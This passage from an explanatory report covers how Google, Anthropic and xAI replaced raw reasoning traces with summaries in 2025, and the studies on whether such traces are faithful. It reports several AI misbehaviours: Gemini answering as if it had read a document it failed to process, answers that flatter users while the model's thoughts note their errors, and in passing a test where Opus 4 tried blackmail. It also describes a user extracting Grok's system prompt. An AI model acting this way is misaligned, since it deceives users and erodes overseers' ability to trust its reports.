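The study also does not support replacing the raw text with a summary. A summarizer that sees only the thinking cannot restore a hint the model never mentioned, and it may drop one the model did mention. Removing the thinking altogether would lose still more, since Young found, by a keyword count, that models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their thinking texts but in only 28.6% of their answers.

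## May and June 2025: Google replaces Gemini 2.5's raw thoughts, and developers object

On 20 May 2025, at its I/O developer conference, Google began returning summaries of Gemini 2.5's reasoning through its API, which for months had returned only answers. The same day, it replaced the raw thoughts shown in AI Studio with summaries.

The conference announcements covered only the first of these changes. Kavukcuoglu presented the summaries as a gain in transparency and hoped they would make Gemini easier to understand and debug. The summaries were also item 28 in Google's *100 things we announced at I/O* (2025). Three days later, *Gemini API I/O updates* (Basu Mallick, Kilpatrick and colleagues, 2025) mentioned the removal of raw thoughts from AI Studio in one sentence, which described the raw text as "updated with the new thought summaries".

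| Where people used Gemini 2.5 | Before 20 May | After 20 May |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini app | Apparently raw thoughts | Summaries |
| Google AI Studio | Raw thoughts | Summaries |
| API | Answers only | Summaries, on request |

Users of Cursor, a coding tool that can run on Gemini, also noticed the change. In a Cursor forum thread, *Thinking models think differently 05/20/2025* (2025), one user recalled that the model used to work out the logic in a "textual back and forth" but now gave only a list of statements about what it was doing. Another user guessed that Cursor had been getting the raw thoughts through a special deal with Google. If so, Google had not cut off every outside program when it removed the thoughts from the API in January.

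### From full thoughts to a summary

Gemini 2.5 still writes its full thoughts before answering and uses them in the answer. The summarizer turns those thoughts into a shorter text with headings, the main details and a note of any tools the model used. Google did not name the summarizer in its announcements, but users on both forums thought it was a smaller model. For the question about the New York call, a developer would now see something like the paragraph headed "Converting the meeting time", without the part where the model considered 8 p.m.

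To get a summary, a program sets `includeThoughts` to true, the same setting that had returned raw thoughts in January. The summary arrives in a part flagged as "thought", as the raw text had. According to the June 2025 version of *Gemini thinking*, Google's guide for developers, a program that waits for the complete reply gets one final summary. A program that streams the reply gets a series of short summaries while the model is still thinking, so a person waiting several minutes has something to read.

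Many people on Google's forum thought the change had also made Gemini's answers worse. Kilpatrick replied in *Massive Regression* that the summary was "purely cosmetic", because the model still reasoned with its full thoughts and the summary came afterwards. He was probably right. Another likely cause of the complaints was the new version of 2.5 Pro that Google had released two weeks before the conference. Kilpatrick acknowledged many reports that it did worse than its predecessor on certain tasks.

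But the change was more than "cosmetic" for people who had been using the thoughts as working material. A user in *Massive Regression* had been splitting tasks into two prompts, and reported that the second no longer worked because the summary left out information it needed. An experienced developer read the thoughts to decide what to keep in a long conversation, since thousands of tokens of reasoning might help with the next step or might be failed attempts that would distract the model. For these users, hiding the thoughts could make the next answer worse even though it didn't affect the current one.

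### Thought signatures

Hiding the reasoning also created a technical problem. A model called through an API keeps no memory between requests, so the developer's program resends the conversation each time. If the program never receives the reasoning, it can't send it back, and a model in the middle of a task would have to repeat its reasoning. Google's solution was the thought signature, an encrypted copy of the reasoning that the program stores and returns but can't read.

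Google's *Thought Signatures*, a later guide, uses the example of a traveller who asks Gemini to check flight AA100 and, if it is delayed, to book a taxi for two hours before departure. Gemini thinks about the request and asks the program to look up the flight. The response would look roughly like this (the summary and signature are invented):

```
"parts": [
  { "thought": true,
    "text": "**Checking the flight.** I'm looking up AA100 first..." },
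  { "functionCall": {
      "name": "check_flight", "args": { "flight": "AA100" } },
    "thoughtSignature": "Rk2vP9..." }
]
```

The program runs the lookup and finds that the flight is delayed until noon. It sends this result to Google along with the earlier messages and the signature. Gemini can then resume its reasoning, and it requests a taxi at 10 a.m. This second request has its own signature. Once the program has booked the taxi, it returns both signatures with the confirmation, and Gemini writes its reply to the traveller.

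Claude 3.7 Sonnet's signatures let Anthropic check that a readable block of thinking was genuine. Google's signatures contain the reasoning itself, which makes them more like the encrypted passages that Anthropic returned when Claude's thinking touched on something dangerous, except that Google encrypted all of the reasoning.

Google made the signatures compulsory for this kind of work in Gemini 3, a later series of models. If a program leaves one out while the model is using tools, the API rejects the request with an error. A conversation brought over from another model has no Gemini signature, so Google lets developers fill the field with a fixed phrase, such as "skip_thought_signature_validator".

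Kilpatrick recommended signatures to people on the forum who used thoughts with tools. Signatures let a program continue a task, but they don't help a person find out why the task went wrong.

### What people had used the thoughts for

The opening post of *Massive Regression* called the change "a fundamental downgrade", asked Google to explain it, and received 107 likes. Google staff first replied on the day of the announcement, confirming that AI Studio would now show summaries and asking how people had used the raw thoughts. One user resented having to plead for something Google had just taken away, but dozens of others answered, so the thread is a detailed record of what raw reasoning was useful for. However, people who never read the thoughts had little reason to post.

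Most of the developers who objected had used the thoughts to debug prompts. One described the usual routine in the thread: write a prompt, see what the model does with it, add conditions, and repeat. Without the thoughts, a developer could see only that something had gone wrong. One subscriber, who needed Gemini to follow a set of custom instructions rigorously and had been reading the thoughts to check that it did, cancelled their subscription. Another user asked in *Massive Regression* how anyone could write system instructions, which apply to a whole conversation, without seeing how they affected the model's thinking.

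Google's staff did not dispute the developers' objections. In *Massive Regression*, a staff member admitted that the summaries lacked the depth people needed, "especially for debugging prompts and validating Gemini's assumptions". Kilpatrick wrote that the developers' case "makes perfect sense". In June, Google's own guide still advised developers who got a disappointing response to "carefully analyze Gemini's reasoning process" and correct the model accordingly, though by then they had only a summary to analyse.

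The assumptions that the staff member mentioned were a second common concern. One user in the thread often asked Gemini to list 200 candidates, rate each one and pick a final top ten. The thoughts had shown within seconds whether the model had misunderstood the request, but now the user had to wait up to five minutes for the answer to find out. The thoughts had also revealed context that the user had forgotten to supply, which the final list often didn't. Another person said that Gemini sometimes failed to process a document and then answered as if it had read it. The raw thoughts made this failure apparent, but nobody could detect it from the answer without already knowing what was in the document.

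Other people read the thoughts for criticism because they found Gemini's answers too flattering and its thoughts blunter. One user in the thread said the thoughts pointed out flaws in their work that the answer avoided. Another gave an example of the kind of line they looked for, in which the model notes that the user is clearly wrong but decides to stay polite and offer praise. These users tended to assume that the blunter version was the model's real opinion, which it may not be. But if it names a specific bug or a gap in an argument, the reader can check it. Neither Kilpatrick nor the API's product manager addressed this use in their replies.

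Google charges for thinking tokens, and a user complained that nobody could verify the count any more. If Gemini writes 5,000 tokens of thoughts, which the summarizer reduces to 200, and an answer of 300, the customer receives 500 tokens of text and pays for about 5,300. Google disclosed this in its guide, explaining that the model has to generate the full thoughts to produce a summary. The API reports the number of thinking tokens, but customers can't check it. API customers had already been paying for thoughts they couldn't read since the start of the year.

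### Complaints about the summaries themselves

People also disliked the summaries themselves. Many described the model as analysing the request, or beginning to understand it, but didn't include what it had understood. A user in *Massive Regression* saw the same paragraph two or three times in a row. Someone who wrote to Gemini in Chinese found that the thinking often didn't appear at all.

One user in the thread made a more serious complaint, that the summaries were "often just plain wrong". The user believed that the summarizer misread the main model's reasoning, and had stopped looking at the thinking window. This claim is hard to assess because the raw text was hidden. The user can't have compared it with the summaries, and must have inferred the errors from answers that didn't match them. Such a mismatch could also occur if the model switched to a different answer late in its reasoning.

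In response, staff offered to improve the summaries. The API's product manager asked developers in *Massive Regression* to help Google reach "just the right amount of detail", and Kilpatrick stressed that the feature was experimental. But most people in the thread wanted the raw text, or at least a switch to choose between the two, rather than better summaries. One doubted that Google could ever make the summaries good enough. This user asked how Google could give developers the detail without also giving it to competitors, if the purpose was to keep the reasoning from competitors, but Google did not answer.

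The product manager made firmer promises about future changes. Developers had complained that Google changed a tool they relied on without warning. The product manager called this a lesson learned and committed Google to giving developers early notice. The product manager also said Google would publish guidelines on API stability when it released the finished versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash.

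### Google's reasons and the users' suspicion

Kilpatrick defended the change differently for each product. In the app, he considered summaries an improvement because very few people read the raw thoughts, or ever would. He gave no figure, but most users of a general assistant plausibly don't want pages of reasoning. For the API, he pointed out that developers had been getting no reasoning at all, so a summary was a step forward. It let a program track what the model was doing across thousands of requests. Users replied that they had asked Google to provide raw thoughts in the API, as it did in AI Studio, but it had instead extended the API's restrictions to AI Studio.

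The product manager did not justify removing the raw thoughts from AI Studio. By his own account, Google had kept them there for developers, whose needs hadn't changed. When a user in the thread asked why, in that case, Google had removed them, he said only that teams sometimes have to weigh "a lot of pros and cons", and did not list any.

Users thought Google wanted to stop competitors from training rival models on the thoughts, which was widely assumed to be why OpenAI had hidden o1's reasoning. The Cursor user who explained the change there assumed the same. TechIssuesToday, a technology news site, noted that Kilpatrick's answer covered user experience and plans for the API but did not address this theory. Others suspected that Google wanted to push them towards its new $250-a-month subscription, but they offered no evidence.

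Concern about distillation is the better guess, mainly because it explains why Google would take away something it had already built and agreed developers needed, which Google's stated reasons don't. But it doesn't fully explain why Google also removed raw thoughts from AI Studio and the app. Several users proposed showing them there while restricting the API, where bulk copying is easiest, and that was roughly the arrangement Google had just abandoned. Either Google believed that people were copying thoughts from AI Studio in damaging quantities, or it had some further reason, such as wanting one format in all its products.

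Later writers have sometimes treated the inference as established. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, write that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic withhold their models' reasoning while citing proprietary concerns. Google's staff did not cite such concerns in their replies to developers. One forum user asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a candid assessment of the thread and got the answer that Google was worried about competitors. The user found this insightful, but the model's input included the users' posts, and its answer mostly repeated their theory.

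### Kambhampati's objection to raw reasoning

The developers assumed that raw thoughts show how a model reaches its answer. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, disputed this in VentureBeat's report on the protest. He said most users can't make sense of the volume of text these models produce. DeepSeek-R1 had written 30 pages of "pseudo-English" for one simple planning problem. He thought people would find summaries easier to follow, but doubted that they reveal much about how the model works internally. As a teacher, he might make many false starts on a new problem, then give students a cleaner explanation that helps them but doesn't show how he found the solution.

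His group's paper argues at length against calling the text "thoughts". A person says "aha" when something has changed in their mind, but when R1 writes it, the only difference at the next step is one more token in the model's context. Training usually rewards only the final answer, so it doesn't ensure that the text is sound. The text may resemble human working simply because the model learned from human writing. Readers recognise some familiar phrases and assume that the rest makes sense.

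### Search logs from the wrong maze

This is hard to test on R1 or Gemini because their reasoning is in ordinary language and often ambiguous. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) therefore trained small models from scratch to find a path through a maze on a 30-by-30 grid, a task in which software can check every step.

Their example reasoning came from A\*, a standard search algorithm. A\* starts at the entrance and keeps a list of cells it could explore next. For each cell it adds the number of steps taken to get there to an estimate of the steps remaining:

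```
total = steps so far + estimated steps to the goal
estimate = horizontal distance + vertical distance
```

A\* explores the cell with the lowest total, adds that cell's neighbours to the list, and repeats this until it reaches the goal. The researchers had A\* log each operation. A model trained on these logs learns to write its own log before giving its path, much as a reasoning model writes its thoughts before its answer. A checking program replays the model's log and rejects it if any step is illegal, such as walking into a wall.

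The researchers trained one model on 500,000 mazes with their correct logs and paths. A second model got the same mazes and paths, but each maze came with the log from a different maze, so the "reasoning" was irrelevant. A third got mazes and paths without logs. The table shows the percentage of new mazes each model solved.

| Training text | Same kind of maze | Mazes with long corridors | Cave-like mazes |
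|---|---|---|---|
| Path only | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Correct log and path | 79.9 | 54.0 | 0.0 |
| Log from another maze, and path | 83.3 | 52.6 | 11.7 |

Writing a log helped the models a lot, but it made little difference whether the log matched the maze. In a second set of models, trained on mazes that can contain loops, those trained with irrelevant logs solved 89.1% of mazes, compared with 56.2% for those trained with correct logs. When the researchers mixed correct and irrelevant logs in the training data, accuracy fell at first and then recovered as the share of irrelevant logs grew. They concluded that a model benefits from a consistent pattern in its training text, whether or not that pattern means anything to a reader.

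They then added reinforcement learning that rewarded correct solutions, as developers of reasoning models do. The accuracy of the model trained on correct logs from the looped mazes rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct solutions that came with a valid log fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

Kambhampati and colleagues report a similar result for question answering. They trained Llama and Qwen models further, and the models trained on incorrect reasoning with correct answers did better than those trained on correct reasoning.

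These experiments show that reasoning text can improve a model's answers without making sense, but they don't show that Gemini's text makes no sense. The models that wrote irrelevant logs did so because the researchers had trained them to, and there is no reason to think Google trained Gemini that way. The model trained on correct logs usually wrote good ones on familiar mazes, where 97.7% of its correct solutions had a log with no illegal steps. In a separate test on harder mazes than it had trained on, that figure fell to 51.8%. The second result is more worrying for developers, who need the reasoning most when a task is hard for the model.

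### What readers get from traces and summaries

Kambhampati's group also tested his claim that people find raw reasoning hard to follow. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) reports a study in which each participant saw five questions with answers and one type of explanation, with 25 people for each type. On a five-point scale for how well they understood the reasoning, people gave R1's raw text 3.46 and summaries of it 4.55. Their frustration scores were 4.58 for the raw text and 2.04 for the summaries. This supports what Kilpatrick said about the app.

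Participants in the same study also rated whether the reasoning was free of major gaps or missing steps. The summaries, each under 100 words, scored 4.54, while the complete text scored 3.33, a warning that summaries can seem more complete than the text they shorten. The researchers also trained four small models on each type of text, and the raw text worked best for three. The version people liked least was therefore generally the most useful for copying the model, which fits the forum's suspicions.

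Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) later ran an experiment, reported in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, to test whether such text helps people spot wrong answers. They recruited people who had finished high school and gave them eight hard science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, each with an AI's answer. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each correct judgment. Some saw only the answer, while others also saw R1's raw reasoning, a summary of it, or arguments for and against the answer. The last column below is derived from the paper's accuracy figures.

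| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Raw reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Summary | 65% | 52% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

The figures don't support Kambhampati and colleagues, who cite this experiment as evidence that raw reasoning and summaries both make people more likely to accept wrong answers. Acceptance of wrong answers barely changed, and with about 100 judgments of wrong answers per group, a two-point difference is too small to be meaningful. Raw reasoning mostly led people to accept more of the correct answers. It didn't protect them from the wrong ones, more than half of which they still accepted. Only the arguments for and against appeared to help people reject wrong answers.

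None of this settles the dispute on the forum, because Kambhampati and the developers were mostly talking about different uses. He objects to trusting an answer just because its reasoning looks good, and recommends checking the answer itself. The developers wanted clues about what to change. If a date appears in the wrong format in Gemini's thoughts, a developer can specify the format and run the prompt again. If the error disappears, the clue was useful, whether or not the thoughts accurately reflected how Gemini reached its answer. The studies didn't test this use, since participants weren't asked to fix a prompt and couldn't rerun anything.

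His objection also applies to summaries, which carry over any flaws in the raw text. Google had introduced the summaries in the name of transparency, but by his account they provide very little.

### Whether the raw thoughts came back

Kilpatrick went furthest towards reversing the decision, writing that restoring raw thoughts in AI Studio was "something we can explore". He also said he could easily imagine raw thoughts becoming "a critical requirement of all AI systems" in the long term, as models do more of their work during reasoning and people need to trace that work. But he didn't commit Google to restoring them, and promised only better summaries in the short term.

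Google does not appear to have restored the raw thoughts. It never announced their return, and Palod and colleagues still described Google in May 2026 as showing users summaries instead of full traces. Google's *Gemini가 생각 중*, a Korean version of its developer guide from the same month, lists an encrypted signature, which is always present, and an optional summary for each step of the model's thinking in the API, but no field for the raw text. The only contrary evidence is an October 2025 copy of the documentation for Firebase, Google's platform for building apps, which still described AI Studio as showing the full thinking process. That wording was most likely outdated.

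## May 2025: Claude 4 returns summaries instead of full reasoning

On 22 May 2025, two days after Google replaced Gemini's raw thoughts with summaries, Anthropic made a similar change when it launched Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The launch post said that a smaller model would condense Claude's reasoning when it ran long. This was necessary only "about 5% of the time", Anthropic said, because most reasoning was short enough to show in full. Customers who wanted the raw text for advanced prompt engineering could contact the sales team about a new Developer Mode.

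Anthropic announced the summaries in three sentences at the end of a section called "Model improvements", after items on memory and the models' reduced tendency to take shortcuts. In February it had argued at length that visible reasoning helps users and researchers, but it didn't revisit that argument in the May post.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet still returned its full reasoning and cost the same as Sonnet 4, so developers who needed the raw text could keep using the older model.

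### Every response, or one in 20

Readers of Anthropic's documentation would have expected a summary with every response, rather than the one in 20 suggested by the launch post. In its guide to moving from Claude 3.7 to Claude 4, Anthropic wrote that the API "returns a summary of Claude's full thinking process", with no exception for short reasoning. An October 2025 copy of the main guide has no exception either, and a table in it lists "full thinking output" for Claude 3.7 and "summarized thinking" for the Claude 4 models.

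Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the two models explains the rule most clearly. The smaller model summarizes only reasoning above a certain length, and Anthropic shows the "vast majority" in full. The system card doesn't distinguish between the app and the API.

Most likely, the API returned short reasoning unchanged and the documentation called everything the API returned a summary, which would make the two statements compatible. This would also explain why the first few lines of the thinking are more detailed than the rest, as the documentation says. Anthropic would have passed on the raw text up to some point and condensed only what followed, which is how it described the system when it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 later in 2025.

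Anthropic's documentation warned developers that the number of output tokens on the bill "will not match" the number they could see. But if 95% of reasoning came through in full, the two numbers should usually have matched. Neither the launch post nor the system card gives the length at which summarizing began. Developers could have checked whether they had the full text for a request by counting the tokens they received and seeing if the total matched the bill.

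Even if the 5% figure was accurate, it counted pieces of reasoning, and the share of the text that Anthropic condensed could have been much larger. Suppose a developer sends 100 requests, and Claude reasons briefly on 95 of them and at length on five (the numbers are invented):

```
95 short ×    500 tokens =  47,500 tokens, shown in full
 5 long  × 20,000 tokens = 100,000 tokens, summarized
```

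Here Anthropic summarizes 5% of the responses but about two thirds of the reasoning.

The rate would also vary between customers. Reasoning models write much more on hard problems, so a company that used Claude only for those might have received a summary nearly every time. Anthropic published the figure on launch day, before most customers had tried the models, and was promoting them for long tasks, including a seven-hour coding job for the Japanese company Rakuten.

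### The same format with different contents

Developers hardly had to change their programs. Anthropic told them that existing requests should work once they replaced the model's name, because a summary arrived in the same field as Claude 3.7's full reasoning. The main differences were these:

| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 4 models |
|---|---|---|
| Readable reasoning | Full text | Summary, or apparently the full text if short |
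| Signature | Shows that Claude wrote the block | Also contains the full reasoning, encrypted |
| Thinking between uses of tools | No | Yes, as a test feature |
| Reasoning tokens on the bill | All | All |
| Access to all the raw text | Every API customer | Through the sales team |

The change was easy to miss because the summaries came in the same format as the raw reasoning. In the sample responses in Anthropic's guide, thinking blocks have no label to show whether the text is raw or summarized. A program that logged Claude's reasoning would have started logging summaries without an error, and a developer who hadn't read the announcement could have mistaken them for Claude's raw reasoning.

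Claude first writes its full reasoning, and a different model then summarizes it. Claude never receives the summary, so a mistake in it can't affect Claude's answer, but Claude also can't correct a summary that misrepresents its reasoning.

With Claude 3.7, programs sent the readable reasoning back, and the signature only verified it. A summary would not give Claude enough to continue from after using a tool, so for Claude 4 Anthropic put an encrypted copy of the full reasoning in the signature, which became much longer. Google had adopted much the same solution for Gemini.

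The guide is inconsistent about the signature field. It explains that the field contains the full thinking, but shortly afterward says the signature exists "solely for verification purposes". The latter description was true of Claude 3.7 and is probably left over from it.

Claude 4 could also think between tool calls. In an example from Anthropic, a user asks for the revenue from 150 units at $50 each and how it compares with the monthly average. Claude calculates $7,500 with a calculator, then thinks about the result and decides what to look up in a database. After the database returns an average of $5,200, Claude thinks again before answering. Claude 3.7 would have done all its thinking before the calculation. The extra thinking gives a developer investigating a wrong answer more reasoning to examine, such as Claude's decision about what to look up. Anthropic therefore began condensing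 Claude's reasoning when that reasoning could explain more of what Claude did. Kilpatrick had made a similar point about Gemini's raw thoughts.

Anthropic described the more detailed opening lines as "particularly helpful for prompt engineering purposes". They probably were, since a reasoning model often starts by restating the task, and a misread instruction is likely to show up there. They are less helpful when the model understands the request but makes a mistake thousands of tokens later.

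The guide also warns that the way Claude's reasoning is summarized may change. Amazon's guide for its cloud customers, which repeats most of Anthropic's rules, specifies that the summarizer's prompt may change. If a step stopped appearing in the summaries, a developer could not be sure whether Claude had changed its approach or the summarizer had new instructions.

### Paying for the full reasoning

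Anthropic charged for every token of reasoning that Claude wrote, however short the summary. Sonnet 4 cost $15 per million output tokens. For a response with 10,000 tokens of reasoning and an answer of 300, the calculation is:

```
reasoning: 10,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $0.1500
answer:       300 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $0.0045
total:                                $0.1545
```

If the summary has 500 tokens, the customer receives 800 tokens of text and pays for 10,300. The reasoning costs 15 cents whether the summary has 50 tokens or 5,000. Anthropic did not charge for writing the summary. The same reasoning would cost 75 cents with Opus 4, at $75 per million tokens.

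A thinking budget of 10,000 tokens likewise limited Claude's full reasoning, not the summary. When a program sent a thinking block back after using a tool, Anthropic also charged for the block as input, at $3 per million tokens for Sonnet 4. Anthropic probably counted the full reasoning, since Claude needs all of it to continue, in which case returning 10,000 tokens would add 3 cents.

The switch to summaries didn't make Claude more expensive. Sonnet 4 cost the same per token as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic charged for the full reasoning of both models. But customers who received a summary could no longer count the tokens they had paid for, as they could with Claude 3.7, and had to trust Anthropic's figure. Gemini users had complained about the same problem. By June 2026, Anthropic was reporting how many of the billed tokens were reasoning, which made costs easier to track, but customers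 still couldn't verify the number.

Willison (2025), in *Updated Anthropic model comparison table*, called the note about billing "frustrating" on launch day. He at first thought it meant developers could no longer estimate their costs from the token counts in the API's replies. On rereading it, he saw that the counts were still usable and only the visible text was shorter.

### Access through the sales team

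Developer Mode kept the raw reasoning available to some customers, an option Google had not offered when it removed Gemini's raw thoughts from AI Studio. Anthropic wrote in the system card that developers could "opt in" to it, but they had to request access. In both the launch post and the documentation, Anthropic directed them to its sales team, and in the documentation it described the need for full reasoning as rare. Amazon's customers had to contact their account team. None of these documents gives a price or the criteria for access.

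Developer Mode probably had its own switch in the API. A July 2025 copy of Anthropic's code library for developers lists an option called `dev-full-thinking-2025-05-14`. Anthropic doesn't explain the option there, but the name fits Developer Mode and nothing else the company had announced. The option presumably worked only for customers Anthropic had approved.

The date in the name, 14 May, is six days before Google switched AI Studio to summaries. This is weak evidence that Anthropic had already built a way around its own summaries by then, and so was not copying Google's announcement. The new Claude models have the same date in their technical names, so Anthropic may have given everything in the release the same label.

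A large company with an account manager could probably get an answer about Developer Mode quickly, but having to talk to a sales team was an obstacle for students, programmers working alone, and the outside researchers who Anthropic had hoped in February would study Claude's reasoning. Those researchers could still use Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but their findings might not apply to the newer models.

### What "preventing misuse" could mean

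Anthropic wrote in its documentation that summaries keep the full benefit of Claude's reasoning "while preventing misuse". It told reporters that it made the change "to preserve visibility for users while better securing our models", a statement quoted in Axios' *Anthropic unveils the latest Claudes with claim to AI coding crown*. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches new frontier models* (2025) reports that the company wanted to secure the models against "potential adversarial attacks". The launch post gives only the length of the reasoning as a reason for summarizing it.

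"Misuse" could have several meanings, including using visible reasoning to write jailbreaks, a risk Anthropic had warned about in February, and distillation, which OpenAI later called "adversarial". The intended meaning isn't clear from any of the four statements, so the only way to narrow it down is to consider what the new rules would have prevented.

Summaries would have been an odd defence against jailbreaks if Anthropic really showed 95% of reasoning in full. Claude probably doesn't need thousands of tokens to decide on a refusal, which means that much of the reasoning that could help an attacker would have stayed visible. Anthropic also continued to encrypt dangerous passages separately in Claude 4. The jailbreak explanation is more plausible if the API summarized all reasoning.

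A wish to prevent distillation fits the length rule better. The longest reasoning tends to come from the hardest problems, and competitors would probably value worked solutions to those most. But the protection was far from complete, because a competitor could still collect Claude 4's shorter reasoning and all of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

Convenience would also explain the length rule, because few people want to read 20,000 tokens of unedited text. SiliconANGLE called the summaries "user-friendly". But if convenience were the only reason, Anthropic could have let every developer turn the summaries off. Instead, it sent developers who wanted the raw text to its sales team, which gave it a chance to decide who received that text. This makes sense if Anthropic was worried about what some customers would do with it.

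The new models' greater power doesn't by itself explain why Anthropic began summarizing their reasoning. Anthropic summarized the reasoning of both Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, but it released only Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, because it could not rule out that the model would give dangerous help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It judged that Sonnet 4 needed only the same safety level as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In Anthropic's tests with prompts that clearly broke its rules, Sonnet 4 responded harmlessly 98.99% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 98.96%. This test doesn't suggest that Sonnet 4 was more willing to help with harmful requests, though it didn't measure the risk of showing the model's reasoning.

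### A smaller part of the launch

Some developers objected immediately. In the main discussion of the launch on Hacker News, a site where programmers share and discuss links, one commenter said they used raw reasoning to find errors in software that extracts data from documents. Another wanted to see when a model was heading in the wrong direction so they could adjust the prompt, and noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had now all hidden the text. A third disliked paying for tokens that customers couldn't see. Gemini's users had made largely the same complaints that week. One commenter would accept the change if Anthropic wanted to stop competitors from training on the reasoning, but did not believe that users wanted the change.

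Others were less troubled. A commenter called swyx, in a copy of the discussion on frontpage, lists the passage about summaries among six highlights of the launch and labels it "Raw CoT available". The label overstates the offer, which was an invitation to contact the sales team.

Willison (2025) also became less concerned after reading more. In *System Card*, he recalled his frustration at hearing that Claude 4 hid some of its reasoning, then quoted the 5% figure and concluded that "mostly you get the whole thing". His conclusion depends on the system card being more accurate than the documentation he had quoted three days earlier, which mentions no exception to summarization.

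The size of this reaction is hard to compare with that of the protest over Google's change. The opening post of *Massive Regression* received 107 likes, and two of the replies received 37 and 38, all for objections to that one change. The Hacker News discussion had 2,013 points, but those were for the launch as a whole. Most of the comments were about other subjects, such as how well the models wrote code, how much text they could take in, and a test in which Opus 4 tried to blackmail an engineer. Willison's long post on the system card covers the summaries in one sentence of his own and a quotation.

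Anthropic had also given people less reason to protest. Unlike Google, it announced its change at launch and applied it only to new models. It told customers they would rarely notice the difference, and those who mostly sent Claude short questions may well have found this to be true.

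## February to December 2025: xAI obscures Grok's reasoning

xAI launched Grok 3 on 17 February 2025, a week before Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning in full. Musk said at the launch that the Grok app obscured some of the model's thoughts to prevent distillation, according to Kowatek's *Elon Musk’s AI company, xAI, releases its latest flagship model, Grok 3*. Google's staff never gave developers that reason for hiding Gemini's thoughts, and Anthropic spoke only of "misuse", but xAI named copying from the start. DeepSeek was then facing accusations that it had distilled OpenAI's models, something xAI had also done, as Musk testified in 2026.

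### What the "Think" button showed

Users pressed "Think" to make Grok 3 reason for between a few seconds and several minutes before it answered. Most of the thoughts were visible but some were hidden, according to Built In's *Elon Musk’s New Grok 3 Model Just Launched, Rivaling Top Models*. The German technology site heise online reported only that at least part of the thought process was hidden, in *xAI releases Grok 3*.

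xAI described the display differently two days after the launch. In xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), the company wrote that the reasoning model's "mind is completely open" and that users could inspect how it reasoned as well as what it answered. This contradicts Musk, unless xAI had stopped obscuring the thoughts in the meantime, and the post mentions no such change. The simpler explanation is that the promotional post overstated what users could see.

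xAI did not explain how it obscured the thoughts, or how many of them. It could have cut sentences out or had another model reword them. For the question about the New York call, a cut might remove the line in which the model notices that the two countries change their clocks on different dates. The gap would then drop from five hours to four for no visible reason. A student model trained on that text would miss the step most worth learning, and a person checking the answer would miss it too. Rewording could keep the step and would protect xAI less. Without knowing which method xAI used, outsiders couldn't judge how much protection it gave.

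In February xAI had not yet added Grok 3 to its API, so anyone who wanted to copy the model's reasoning in bulk would have had to automate a consumer app. Google was still showing Gemini's thoughts in its own app, so xAI was more cautious than Google about such copying.

### The instruction about Musk and Trump

On the first weekend after the launch, people asked Grok 3 in "Think" mode who spread the most misinformation. In its reasoning, they saw mention of an explicit instruction not to name Donald Trump or Elon Musk. A reporter reproduced this once, according to TechCrunch's *Grok 3 appears to have briefly censored unflattering mentions of Trump* (2025), but by Sunday morning, 23 February, Grok was naming Trump again.

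Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that xAI places before every conversation, included the instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". VentureBeat's *xAI’s new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* credits the exact wording to screenshots from a user called Wyatt Walls. According to eWeek, a user obtained the instruction by asking Grok to print all the rules it followed when choosing sources for such a question.

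Grok's reasoning described a ban on mentioning two people, but the prompt told Grok which sources to ignore. Someone who read only the reasoning would have learned that xAI was interfering with the answer, but would have had the details slightly wrong. They also couldn't have been certain that the instruction existed, since a model can describe an instruction it never received.

Igor Babuschkin, who led engineering at xAI, confirmed the instruction that Sunday. He wrote that an employee had added it thinking it would help, but that it was "obviously not in line with our values". xAI removed it once users complained (The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025)). Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that Babuschkin blamed a former OpenAI employee. He also said that Musk had not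 been involved.

Babuschkin also argued that the system was "working as it should" and said he was glad xAI kept its prompts open, according to Windows Central's *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after misinformation*. The prompts did provide the proof, but the visible reasoning had alerted people who had asked an ordinary question and had no reason to ask for Grok's instructions. Although xAI was obscuring the displayed reasoning, it had not removed a line that embarrassed the company, which fits Musk's statement that the purpose of obscuring it was to prevent copying.

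### Raw reasoning from the smaller model

xAI had promised in February to offer both the standard and the reasoning models through its API within weeks. The Grok 3 models arrived there in April, but the full-size one came without reasoning. A copy of xAI's developer guide from 10 April, Apidog's *Reasoning*, states that only two versions of Grok 3 Mini, a smaller and cheaper model, could reason. Developers therefore had no access through the API to the reasoning that xAI had obscured in the app.

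For Grok 3 Mini, by contrast, xAI supplied what the guide calls the "raw thinking trace". It came in a field called `reasoning_content`, the name DeepSeek used. A reply to the question about the call would have looked roughly like this (the text is invented):

```
"message": {
  "reasoning_content": "The call is at 3 p.m. in New York, user is in London...",
  "content": "Your call starts at 7 p.m. in London."
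}
```

Two other accounts agree that developers received the full text. Box's *xAI Grok 3 Mini Beta model card*, written for the file-storage company's customers, describes the traces as raw and accessible. The Decoder's *Grok 3 Mini turns up the heat* reports that xAI sent a full trace with every response to make the model's behaviour more transparent.

The example in xAI's guide asks for 101 times 3. The printed reasoning multiplies the numbers and checks the result in a few short lines, well under 100 tokens, but the guide gives the number of reasoning tokens as 310. xAI probably shortened the sample or took the count from another run. If the sample is complete and the count is from the same run, the "raw" field would have left out most of the reasoning.

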